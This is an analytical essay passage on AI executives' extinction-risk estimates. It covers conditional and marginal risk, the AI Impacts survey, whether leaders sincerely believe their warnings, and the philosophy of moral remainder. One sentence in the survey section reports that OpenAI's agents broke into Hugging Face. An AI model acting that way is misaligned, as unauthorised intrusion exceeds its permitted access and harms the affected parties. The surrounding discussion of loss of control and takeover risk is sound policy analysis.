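A third speaker might give the same overall figure as the second, 20 percent, because he thinks superhuman AI has only a 25 percent chance of arriving but an 80 percent chance of killing everyone if it does. He would put his effort into preventing anyone from building it, whereas the second speaker, who thinks it is probably coming, would work on making it safer.

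The title of Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional claim. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* summarizes the condition as laboratories building superhuman AI with present methods. A reader who accepted the claim could still have a low p(doom) if she expected governments to forbid building such AI.

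Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Newspapers could easily leave out that condition and make 70 percent look like his overall estimate. His overall estimate could be much lower. Suppose, for illustration, that he thought regulation or a slowdown had an even chance of happening and would cut the risk to 10 percent. His overall estimate would then be 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 10, or 40 percent.

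Low estimates can also depend on unstated conditions. A comment published with Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* suggests that some optimistic forecasters assume governments will ban or seriously curb the technology. If so, citing their estimates as a reason not to regulate would reverse their meaning.

Organisers of a public event at Harvard added the word "unimpeded" to a standard survey question about AI risk. Before the event, the audience's average answer was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among AI researchers who had answered the original question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists the added word as one of several possible causes of the difference. The audience had also chosen to attend an event about AI risk, which probably had a larger effect.

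### The risk that one company adds

Suppose a leader supplied everything: a 25 percent chance that AI kills everyone by 2040, assuming that no treaty stops its development. Listeners still wouldn't know his own company's marginal risk:

marginal risk = P(catastrophe if the company takes part) − P(catastrophe if it abstains)

Two leaders could both say 25 percent even though one's company lowers the risk and the other's raises it. The first believes that if his company stayed out, a more careless rival would take its place and the risk would be 27 percent. By his estimate, his company's marginal risk is 25 − 27, or minus 2 points, so its participation makes everyone slightly safer. The second leader's company mostly makes its rivals hurry, and if it stayed out, the risk would be 22 percent. Its marginal risk is 25 − 22, or plus 3 points.

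If the catastrophe is extinction, a 3-point increase in its probability amounts to about 249 million expected deaths, based on the world population of 8.3 billion that Scripps News gives, or 246 million based on 8.2 billion. Expected deaths are an average over possible outcomes. In the scenario itself either everyone dies or nobody does, but on this measure the 3-point increase counts the same as the certain death of 249 million people. By the same arithmetic, the first leader's company prevents 166 million expected deaths. Neither calculation includes the cures and wealth that the leaders hope for, or the people who would never be born.

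A leader could state a 25 percent risk whether their company raises the risk or lowers it. Judging the company requires its marginal risk, the difference between the risk with the company and the risk without it. Leaders almost never state that figure. The percentages that Musk gave in Riyadh and to Cruz, and those that Amodei gave to Axios, are all totals. The race rationale implies that the marginal risk is negative, but it doesn't include an estimate of its size.

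Employees reason the same way. SMARTmania reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk, though he did not say by how much. Irving doubts the companies' version of this argument. He told Reuters that they overestimate how much the race is a coordination problem, and that they could stop on their own.

A leader might reasonably hesitate to publish the number, because it is the difference between two guesses. Amodei's range of 10 to 25 percent is 15 points wide, several times the gap between the two imaginary companies. Someone can be unsure of the odds and still know the difference, as a driver can be sure that a seat belt helps in a crash without knowing his chance of crashing. But researchers have measured the effect of seat belts, and nobody can measure Anthropic's effect by rerunning the AI race without it.

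Even an accurate estimate of one company's marginal effect on the risk can mislead when several companies are racing. Suppose the risk is 25 percent with four companies at the frontier. If any one of them left, the others would absorb its staff and customers, and the risk would rise to 26 percent. If all four stopped, it would fall to 10 percent. Each leader can then truthfully say that his company's exit would raise the risk by one point, although the four companies together add 15 points. A good marginal figure for one company therefore doesn't show that the industry as a whole reduces the risk. In such a case the useful step is a joint slowdown, which Amodei now advocates.

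### The AI Impacts survey

Others also give figures of this size. AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals in 2023. It got 2,052 replies (10 percent) and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The main question asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean answer was 18.3 percent and the median was 10 percent.

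In 2023 the median was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. The median then doubled to 10 percent, while the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a modest number of researchers moving from 5 to 10 would be enough to double the median. The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. Hanania reports that a quarter of the researchers gave 1 percent or less and a quarter gave 25 percent or more, some as high as 100. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

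The survey question is incomplete by the tests above. It names an event, but that event combines two outcomes, so a respondent who expects humans to survive without power over their own future gives the same answer as one who expects everybody to die. It also sets no period or condition. In 2023, a version that specified the next 100 years produced a mean of 14.4 percent, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), only slightly lower than the 16.2 percent for the open-ended version. These researchers evidently placed most of the risk within a century.

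About 1,490 people, one in thirteen of those invited, answered one of the three versions of the question. Of these, 51 percent gave odds of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. If Amodei, Musk and the researchers all meant the same event, Amodei's 25 percent would put him in roughly the most worried quarter of the researchers, and Musk's 10 to 20 percent would put him between the middle and that quarter.

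The other twelve in thirteen did not answer, and nobody knows what they think. People who worry about extinction may be more likely to answer a survey about it, or less likely because they are too busy. Researchers at frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers publish less and less in the places where AI Impacts found people to survey. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published, so they predate the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

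The wording also affects the answers. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts asks people to think aloud while they take test versions of the survey, and it asks similar questions in several ways because earlier rounds showed that framing changes the results. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in the 2023 round, between 38 and 51 percent of researchers gave extinction at least a 10 percent chance, depending on the version of the question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised that round for its framing of the question. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, who could name their main concern in their own words, only 3 percent named existential risk. As Portfolio observes, this doesn't contradict the survey, since a person can put extinction at 10 percent and still think mostly about other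 problems.

Language models give a similar answer. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers to the AI Impacts question. According to the paper, these are not independent judgements, because the models probably echo their training data, including published polls of experts. People's estimates may not be independent either. Researchers and executives have been reading one another's numbers for years, so the popularity of 10 percent is weaker evidence than it would be if each of them had worked it out alone.

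### Whether the forecasters know anything

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, object that the people who make these forecasts have no special knowledge of what they are forecasting. Someone can know a lot about training language models without knowing how likely a civilisation is to collapse, or how governments would respond in the months before a collapse.

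Insurers can price fire risk from records of past fires, but there are no records of species destroyed by their own machines. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an older forum post, argues that any estimate ought to start from zero, the number of times humanity has gone extinct, and that forecasts more than five years ahead are almost useless for policy. The zero is weak evidence, because nobody would be alive to record an extinction. But the AI Impacts survey results support the post's doubts about long-range forecasts. The researchers surveyed gave 2042 as the year by which machines have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked when machines could take over every occupation, they gave 2098. A 56-year gap between answers to such similar questions gives little reason to think the respondents can forecast reliably.

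Heidy Khlaaf, who once worked on safety at OpenAI and is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a related objection in the Scripps News article. She says scientific claims have to be falsifiable. If humanity is still here in 2040, someone who said 25 percent can reply that they gave that outcome a 75 percent chance.

Narayanan and Kapoor think this uncertainty should restrain governments. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification than restrictions based on harm that has already occurred, especially if there are milder ways of dealing with the danger. They prefer to make society more resilient. But the essay the newsletter is named after, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes its own thesis as partly "a prediction about the foreseeable future of AI", and argues that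 people can keep control of AI without drastic measures. If knowledge of the future is as poor as they say, that prediction is uncertain too, and so is the estimate of zero that Nvidia's Jensen Huang gave CBS News.

Their objection is strongest when it concerns what other people should do with a leader's number. A legislator has no obligation to adopt Amodei's 25 percent, but Amodei already holds that belief himself. A subjective probability measures how strongly someone believes something, which shows in what he is willing to stake on it. A bus driver who thinks there is a one-in-four chance that a bridge will collapse shouldn't drive passengers across it, even if he is no engineer, the figure is only a hunch, and nobody really knows the odds. He can inspect the bridge and change his mind, or he can take another road.

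Geoffrey Hinton seems to treat his own figure this way. In the BBC interview where he defended 10 percent, he also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it" and that "we should obviously be cautious", according to International Business Times. *The AI Risk Spectrum* likewise accepts that no objective probability is available but still considers experts' estimates useful for setting priorities.

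Leaders who give a percentage can either act as if they believe it or revise it. They contradict themselves if they quote it when they ask for regulation and call it a gut feeling when they approve the next training run. People can therefore hold leaders to the number, though this doesn't make it accurate or give the public a reason to believe it.

### Whether the number matters

Asked at the New York hearing whether anyone could quantify the risk, OpenAI's witness, Morgan Dwyer, replied, "I don't know", and added that it didn't matter whether the chance of something catastrophic was 1, 10 or 20 percent. Dwyer said that "none of these levels is remotely acceptable" and that the commitment to safety is what matters.

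If the highest acceptable risk is far below 1 percent, the differences between the three figures don't matter for deciding whether the risk is acceptable. All three are too high, and arguing over which is correct only delays doing something about the risk. Similarly, according to another comment on Hanania's essay, either 2 or 17 percent would call for cutting the risk by a few orders of magnitude. Even a 1 percent chance of extinction amounts to 83 million expected deaths.

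The number matters to anyone choosing between imperfect options, as the companies are according to the race rationale. Cutting the risk from 20 percent to 1 percent would prevent about 1.6 billion expected deaths and still leave it at a level that Dwyer calls unacceptable. Someone who refused to distinguish between the two levels would have no reason to prefer the lower one. Marginal risk is the same kind of comparison. OpenAI could not claim that its presence in the race makes the world safer without numbers, or at least a judgement about whether the risk is larger with OpenAI in the race or without it.

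Dwyer also proposed that OpenAI should train a model only if it can make "an extremely strong case" that it can keep the model under human control. "Extremely strong" needs a number or an equivalent threshold, because a case that leaves a 5 percent chance of failure is strong by most businesses' standards but far too weak by Dwyer's. The proposed standard also applies to a different risk from the one in the question. The 1, 10 or 20 percent covers the risk from all AI developers, whereas the standard covers only OpenAI's own models. OpenAI could meet it in full while the overall danger stayed at 20 percent because of other developers.

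But if Dwyer's standard is OpenAI's policy, then by training a frontier model OpenAI implies that the chance of losing control of it is far below 1 percent. OpenAI could publish its estimate for each model, with the evidence, and outsiders could check it much more easily than a p(doom).

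## Whether the leaders believe their own estimates

Anyone who takes the warnings as signs of guilt, or as proof that the leaders knew the risk, first has to show that the leaders mean them. A leader who announces a 25 percent chance of catastrophe but privately puts it near zero has no gamble to feel guilty about, and his statement doesn't show that he knew of a danger. The statement can still deceive people, since legislators might pass laws because of it and investors might pay more for his shares.

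Leaders could also state lower odds than they believe. A leader who says 10 percent but privately believes 50 percent is hiding how large a risk he is willing to take.

### The marketing hypothesis

Anyone who warns that a product might end civilisation is also claiming that it is extremely powerful. Newcomer's *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark* (June 2026) describes a growing view in Silicon Valley that Anthropic's dire warnings are excellent advertising, because every company wants a model strong enough to threaten global security.

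Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and so helps to spread them. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the term to Cory Doctorow's complaint about Meta. Doctorow mocks the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps "flogging to investors", meaning Meta's supposed power to make people buy things. A critic who warns that Meta controls minds is repeating Zuckerberg's sales pitch. AI companies, however, make both the boasts and the warnings. The term fits journalists and campaigners who repeat a leader's p(doom) better than it fits the leader, and it leaves open whether the leader believes the estimate.

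Critics also think the leaders give these warnings to bring about regulation that suits their companies. In 2025 Amodei told *60 Minutes* that he wanted "responsible and thoughtful regulation". Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* replied that only Anthropic and other rich incumbents could afford to comply, so the rules would shut out newcomers. Ivan Sascha Sheehan, a dean at the University of Baltimore, made the same argument in RealClearMarkets' *Anthropic's Altruism and Strategic Interest*. He wrote that for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, strict regulation seems to be more a protection from competitors than a restraint.

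The best-connected supporter of the marketing hypothesis is David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar and now chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In May 2025 he said on the All-In podcast that Amodei had a habit of announcing "the most sensationalist version of what could be a legitimate concern". That October he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was trying to bend regulation to its own advantage. In August 2026 he attacked a plan for a body that would test models before release, calling it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. He said Amodei and Hassabis were behind the plan. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan account, collects these remarks.

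Most of this is evidence that the warnings could benefit Anthropic. Reason adds evidence that Amodei exaggerates, although about jobs rather than extinction. It quotes the economic policy analyst Robert Atkinson, who calculated that the loss of entry-level office jobs Amodei forecast would equal about six weeks of normal labour market turnover. If Atkinson is right, the forecast is less frightening than it sounds, but Amodei may still sincerely believe it. When the interviewer raised the suspicion that Anthropic's warnings were "safety theater", Amodei answered, "we're not always gonna be right, but we're calling it as best we can". Reason called this equivocation.

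Sacks said on the podcast that losing control of a superintelligence was a legitimate worry, but that Anthropic was hyping it far beyond the evidence. A leader who exaggerates the risk as 25 percent might still sincerely believe it is 5 percent, which would be an enormous risk to take with everyone's lives. Sacks also said that the testing body would slow the whole industry horribly. An incumbent might accept that in return for fewer competitors, but its own models would be delayed too.

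The Newcomer article argues that Anthropic's message is good marketing because it is sincere. Anthropic's founders came from a community preoccupied with AI risk and had worried about the release of ChatGPT. Their support for regulation helps them recruit researchers, who are scarce and often share their fears. If this is right, critics cannot show that Amodei disbelieves the warnings just by proving that they are good for business.

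### What the warnings cost

Anthropic also told investors, in the filing for its stock-market flotation, that its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. A Reuters story, published by The Jerusalem Post as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, said that Anthropic also planned to caution them about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". These warnings are weak evidence of what Amodei fears, because companies list every risk they can think of in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by disappointed shareholders.

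Jacob Coxon's warning did draw a backlash. Sacks demanded that the flotation be paused until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". Michael also said the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, but that move followed a separate dispute over safeguards on military use.

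Anthropic went public even though its leaders had warned that AI could cause human extinction. Wilcox (2026), in a hostile opinion column titled *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, says the company was worth roughly $1.5 trillion at the time. Nobody can tell from the price whether investors bought because of the warnings or in spite of them.

### Early statements and private emails

Private statements are better evidence than public ones of what a leader believes, because someone who is only pretending has little reason to keep it up among colleagues. A reader might start out thinking a leader is equally likely to be sincere or pretending. An interview that a sincere leader and a pretender would both give should leave that reader 50 percent confident that the leader is sincere. A private email that a sincere leader is ten times as likely as a pretender to write should raise that confidence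 to 10 in 11, or about 91 percent.

Musk's lawsuit against Altman made emails between them public, and *OpenAI email archives* compiles the messages. When Altman emailed Musk in May 2015 to suggest an AI project, OpenAI did not exist and he had no model to advertise. He promised in that email that their project would "aggressively support all regulation", and in June he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement".

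The founders also discussed how a catastrophe might happen. In January 2016 Musk forwarded them a message from a correspondent who thought that publishing AI research openly could increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever explained in reply that if AI improved very suddenly, and a safe system was harder to build than an unsafe one, open publication would help someone unscrupulous with a great deal of hardware to build the unsafe one. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. Seven weeks later, in an email about salaries, Musk wrote that "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress".

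Much of this private fear was about who would control AI. Musk was afraid of what he called DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In 2017 Sutskever and another founder, Greg Brockman, told Musk that he could end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", in an email quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. Someone can fear an AI dictatorship without expecting extinction. The probability Musk gave in February 2016 was of DeepMind succeeding, which he thought would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years. The lawsuit emails contain nothing comparable about Hassabis, who appears in them mainly as the man the founders feared.

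The emails also give the marketing hypothesis some support. They show that the founders, though afraid of AI, were managing what the public heard from them. Sutskever thought sharing everything was the right short-term strategy "for recruitment purposes". Musk told Altman the whole point of the launch announcement was "to attract top talent". Altman suggested holding back a letter about regulation until OpenAI was under way, then releasing it as something he had been thinking about since then.

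Even people who worked closely with Altman found his motives hard to read. During the 2017 quarrel, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him that his stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" A reader commenting under the archive doubts there is a sharp line between ethical motives and self-interest. He suspects that Musk, and probably Altman, believe they are doing the best thing for humanity but are confused in ways that favour themselves. If so, the leaders are sincere about the danger, but self-interest affects their judgment of who should build the technology.

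### Jacob Coxon and his colleagues

Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from huge quantities of data. In a thread on X he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and "this is not a marketing stunt". He also said that many executives and senior researchers worded their comments to the press "to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. If Coxon is right, the leaders understate their fears in public, whereas critics who call the warnings marketing suspect them of exaggerating.

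He gave up money by leaving after four months, because Anthropic's shares vest after six. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned shares in OpenAI, though, and an industry-wide scare could affect their price. He did not name the executives he had overheard.

Sceptics think someone organised the publicity. In the partisan newsletter *Follow the Power*, amuse points out that The Wall Street Journal published its story about 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and that three professional AI-safety advocates shared the thread within 15 minutes. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021, is also behind a fund that supports some of the groups involved, though amuse concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post. Wilcox adds that a communications firm was seeking interviews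 for Coxon.

Coxon may still have meant every word, since people who want to be heard often brief a newspaper first. His warning would also have been a strange advertisement for Anthropic to arrange, because he called the company irresponsible while it was preparing to sell shares. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* said he might complicate the sale. The newsletter's better point is that he disclosed no hidden incident. When *Wired* asked him whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he said, "No, not yet."

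Two colleagues who still worked at Anthropic backed him the same evening. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the odds at more than 10 percent within a decade. He also said that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one (Fortune, 2026). His remark about the lack of a plan is unlikely to have been marketing, because it undermines the claim that Anthropic is the careful developer.

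Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight research team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff may be more worried because they see unreleased models first and so know more. They also tend to own more shares, so they would be expected to sound more worried if the warnings were marketing. Or they may have joined early because they were already worried. Marks's remark is consistent with all three explanations, but it makes it unlikely that only junior staff are worried and executives are humoring them.

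The journalists Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen say they have talked to dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI over several months, and describe them as "increasingly spooked and concerned". According to Qureshi, Jasmine Sun, a writer who attends Silicon Valley parties and conducts off-the-record interviews, likewise found researchers who think there is some chance their technology will kill everyone and build it anyway. Staff who talk to reporters still have an audience, but those who talk off the record get no public credit for sounding responsible.

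In July, about 1,400 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter asking the American government to develop ways to slow automated AI research. Signing required little of them, but people running a public-relations campaign would not usually ask the government to find ways to slow their product.

### The Palisade interviews

Palisade Research asked the current and former AI company staff it filmed whether their warnings about AI were marketing. They said their fears were sincere. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, who gave the most careful answer, said viewers should certainly distrust what she said because the laboratory paid her (Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*).

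Her warning applies to reassurance as well as alarm. Someone employed by a laboratory has reason to make its product sound powerful, but also to make her own job sound defensible. The warning doesn't apply in the same way to those who have left, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, or Jeffrey Ladish, the only interviewee from Anthropic. Ladish left because he thought AI needed real government oversight. Former staff may have other interests, such as careers in AI safety, and Palisade, which says it broadly agrees with Coxon, is not neutral either. When SMARTmania described the series, Palisade had recorded 22 interviews and published 12, so it also chose what the public saw first.

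The series is evidence that a number of people who build or have built these systems really are afraid of them, including some who no longer earn anything from saying so. It is indirect evidence about the chief executives, whom Palisade did not interview.

### "If they believed it, they would stop"

Two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Sacks told CBS News that it made no sense to run a frontier AI company "if you think Frontier AI is going to end humanity". He thought Amodei should explain how he would make AI safe or let someone else lead the company. "If you can't control it, then don't do it," he said, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. Many people react similarly when they first hear the leaders' figures. They reason that Amodei would stop if he believed what he says, so he must not believe it.

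The argument needs three further premises:

1. He wants to avoid the catastrophe more than he wants anything he would lose by stopping.
2. He thinks that stopping would make the catastrophe less likely.
3. He does what these wants and beliefs give him reason to do.

If all three are true, his carrying on shows that he doesn't believe his estimate. Otherwise, he may believe it and still carry on.

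The first premise is doubtful for anyone who expects great benefits from AI. Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’* lists the promised benefits as one reason laboratories continue. Amodei might accept a 25 percent chance of disaster for a 75 percent chance of a very good outcome, as a patient might accept a dangerous operation. The comparison doesn't justify his choice, because the patient risks only his own life, but it shows how Amodei could believe his estimate and still build AI.

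The race rationale is an argument against the second premise, because it implies that stopping would raise the risk. Down To Earth gives another reason for continuing, which is that nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it, just as engineers can't fully test a spacecraft on the ground. This reasoning works for accidents that people survive and can learn from, but it fails if the first accident kills everyone.

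Sacks told CBS that if American companies paused, China would "race ahead". Amodei might think so too, so Sacks can't treat Amodei's decision to keep building AI as proof that he doesn't believe his own estimate.

The race rationale may justify staying near the front, but it doesn't justify every release or every increase in speed. A laboratory with a six-month lead could delay a model for one month and still be ahead. A leader who refuses to do so needs another explanation, such as revenue. Geoffrey Irving made a similar complaint to Reuters about Amodei's essay and Altman's endorsement of it: "Their version of pacing the frontier is 'don't speed up a lot'."

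The rationale also depends on an honest view of rivals. Coxon told Mills that people inside Anthropic sometimes seemed to have "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help them justify pushing ahead. In his thread, published in Croatian in Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, he argued that anyone who enters the race should be extraordinarily confident that no better path is available. A leader who overestimates his rivals may believe both his p(doom) and his justification for building, even though the justification is wrong.

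The argument's strength also depends on who makes it. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told Palisade that the companies would not stop building these systems if he left. He is probably right, since DeepMind can replace one researcher. Hassabis and Amodei can't say the same as easily, because as chief executives they decide what their companies build and how fast.

The third premise, that people act on what they believe, often fails in ordinary life. Many smokers believe that cigarettes cause cancer and keep smoking. A chief executive has a fortune and a reputation to protect and thousands of employees who depend on him, and any of these could keep him from acting on his beliefs. Some people do act on theirs by leaving, as Coxon and Ladish did, although their leaving also changes who remains.

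Continuing to build frontier AI doesn't prove that a leader disbelieves his own estimate of extinction risk. But a leader who believed it would at least try to reduce the risk in ways that competition doesn't prevent. If he does none of this, there is good reason to doubt that the estimate guides his decisions.

### Three ways to hold an estimate

A person who fully believes there is a 25 percent risk of extinction uses that estimate when making decisions. Another might state it to legislators or interviewers without ever letting it affect a decision. A third might sincerely believe it when asked and feel frightened at home, but keep it out of mind at work. Most people likewise know that they will die but rarely think about it.

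Coxon described something like this last condition at OpenAI. He wrote that many people there had not deeply taken in the risks to civilisation, whereas people at Anthropic understood them well but were racing to get there first (Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*). Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, summarised his complaint as the industry's failure to internalise the "civilizational stakes".

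The figure may also not be a literal estimate. Axios reports that inside AI labs, a p(doom) of 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Someone who uses it that way is sincere, but means "I have no idea, and it could be terrible" rather than odds he would bet on. That would help explain how people can say 10 percent so calmly, but it would not excuse them, since being unable to rule out everyone's death is also a reason for care.

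If a leader fully believes his own estimate, that should be visible in decisions that cost money and that the race doesn't force. He would tell investors and employees what he tells legislators. He would publish the conditions under which he would stop, and keep to them when they became inconvenient. He would also reward caution. Palisade's interviewees said that laboratories celebrate people who build new models more than those who urge restraint, and chief executives have considerable control over whom their companies celebrate.

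The leaders' actions in the autumn of 2026 are mixed evidence of whether they believe their estimates. OpenAI held back a more powerful model that September, which gave its competitors an opening. Altman also postponed OpenAI's flotation, citing safety, though Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* says he may only have announced a delay OpenAI was already planning. Amodei gave his warning to investors as well as the public, which counts against the idea that he tailors it to each audience. But he went ahead with his own company's flotation, and both companies launched new models in the same month their leaders called for a slower pace.

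It is harder to tell a leader who merely professes the estimate from one who believes it but keeps it apart from his work, because both may usually behave the same way. They should differ when somebody asks them to use the number in a decision. Suppose a board member asks, just before a launch, how much the new model adds to the 25 percent. The leader who believes the estimate would be troubled by the question and might postpone the launch. The one who only professes it would be irritated, because he never meant it to apply to a product. Outsiders don't attend those meetings, though the independent evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside each laboratory might, if the companies let them.

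## Moral remainder and what would show it

A leader who fully believes there is a 25 percent chance of catastrophe has good reason to be frightened, but he need not think he is doing anything wrong. People can fear earthquakes without feeling guilty about them. Observers who hear a guilty conscience in the leaders' warnings are therefore claiming both that the leaders are sincere and that they recognise a moral remainder, meaning the wrong, and the fitting guilt or debt, that remains even after a justified choice.

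### What remains after a justified choice

The idea of moral remainder comes from the British philosopher Bernard Williams's 1965 essay "Ethical Consistency". His best-known example is Agamemnon, who commands the Greek expedition to Troy in a tragedy by Aeschylus. The goddess Artemis traps the fleet with bad weather, and a prophet announces that it can sail only if Agamemnon sacrifices his daughter Iphigeneia. He owes it to the expedition to sail and to his daughter not to kill her. As Fives (2024) explains in *Moral obligation as a conclusive reason*, Williams thought that such conflicts are real and that Agamemnon does some wrong whichever he chooses. He chooses the expedition, but his duty to Iphigeneia doesn't end with that decision.

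Williams thought moral claims were in some ways more like desires than beliefs. Someone who believes a train leaves at nine and then learns it leaves at ten drops the old belief. But someone who has to choose between two weddings on the same day may still wish he had been at the other one. In *Are ‘Dirty Hands’ Possible?* (2022), the political philosopher Stephen de Wijze follows Williams in thinking that an overridden duty can persist as that wish does. Unlike a desire, though, a duty doesn't go away when someone loses interest in it, and Williams wrote that a moral claim is "something that I may not ignore".

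Most broken obligations leave no serious moral remainder. In one of de Wijze's examples, a parent breaks a promise to take a child to the park because someone very ill needs care, and can make up for it with another walk and an ice cream. In his other example, a police chief threatens a kidnapper with torture to save an abducted child. Even if the threat was the right choice, the chief can't make up for it with something equally good. De Wijze takes this distinction from the philosopher Lisa Tessman, who asks whether anything could replace or compensate for what was lost. A leader who exposes everyone alive to a chance of death is much closer to the police chief than to the parent, since after an extinction there would be nobody to compensate.

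Critics object that if an act is right all things considered, no wrong can remain. De Wijze replies that the overridden duty no longer determines what to do but keeps its moral force.

Fives also thinks Williams has to explain why Agamemnon should feel regret for not acting on his duty to his daughter, even though that duty may survive as a reason. Likewise, whether the AI leaders are wronging anyone is a separate question from what they ought to feel. A leader's guilt, or lack of it, doesn't settle whether they are doing wrong.

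### The lorry driver

In "Moral Luck", Williams described a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own and feels terrible about it. A passer-by may feel ordinary regret that the child died, but the driver regrets that he killed the child. Williams called this agent-regret, and only the person who did the thing can feel it. The philosopher Jake Wojtowicz, in *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect*, stresses that agent-regret isn't guilt, because nobody can criticise the way the man drove.

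Wojtowicz also discusses a real woman given the pseudonym Patricia in a New Yorker article. The sun blinded her while she was driving, and she hit and killed a motorcyclist. Friends cooked and cleaned for her and told her it was "just an accident", which she could not stand. "I hit him!" she told the reporter. "Why does nobody understand this?" She wrote to the state's attorney asking him to lock her up. Wojtowicz assumes for the sake of argument that she was not at fault. He suggests that she wanted to be punished because it would at least be a recognition that she, and not merely the sun, had killed a man.

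Other feelings about driving are easy to confuse with agent-regret:

- Fear doesn't depend on having done anything. A passenger on an icy road can be as afraid of an accident as the driver is.
- Guilt requires a fault. Wojtowicz borrows an example of a careless driver who hits the child because he is slightly drunk, isn't wearing his glasses and isn't watching the road. This man should feel guilty.
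- Remorse adds a wish to put things right. The careless driver might feel guilty and hide from the child's parents. If he felt remorse, he would want to go to them and make amends.

The police chief did something terrible to the kidnapper, but if the threat was justified, he also did what he should have done. De Wijze thinks this calls for a feeling distinct from ordinary remorse. In *Tragic-Remorse* (2005), de Wijze named this feeling and described it as fitting for good people whose justified acts leave a moral stain. Someone who feels ordinary remorse thinks there is something wrong with him. The police chief instead feels compromised and dirtied, and recognises the harm he did, but he needn't wish he had chosen differently.

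The feeling that would suit the head of an AI company depends on whether the race rationale is sound. If building frontier AI really is better than leaving it to others, tragic-remorse looks right. But de Wijze has in mind cases where other people's evil actions or projects force the choice. AI company leaders say something like this about one another, but a leader who helped to start the race can't blame it entirely on other people, so ordinary remorse would suit him better. Agent-regret would be too lenient in either case, because the lorry driver had no particular reason to expect a child in the road, whereas Musk and Amodei have given odds of catastrophe.

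### Machiavelli, Weber and Camus

Walzer describes three traditions of thought about how a leader who accepts that he has dirty hands should live with his guilt.

Niccolò Machiavelli taught that good men who want to found or reform a state must learn how not to be good. Like Romulus, who murdered his brother, they may have to commit crimes. If they succeed, they win power and glory, and other people either agree that the results justified the crimes or forget the crimes. Walzer complains that a Machiavellian hero "has no inwardness" and that Machiavelli never says what the man thinks of himself or what penalty he deserves. An AI executive of this kind would expect everyone to forget the risk he took once his models had cured cancer.

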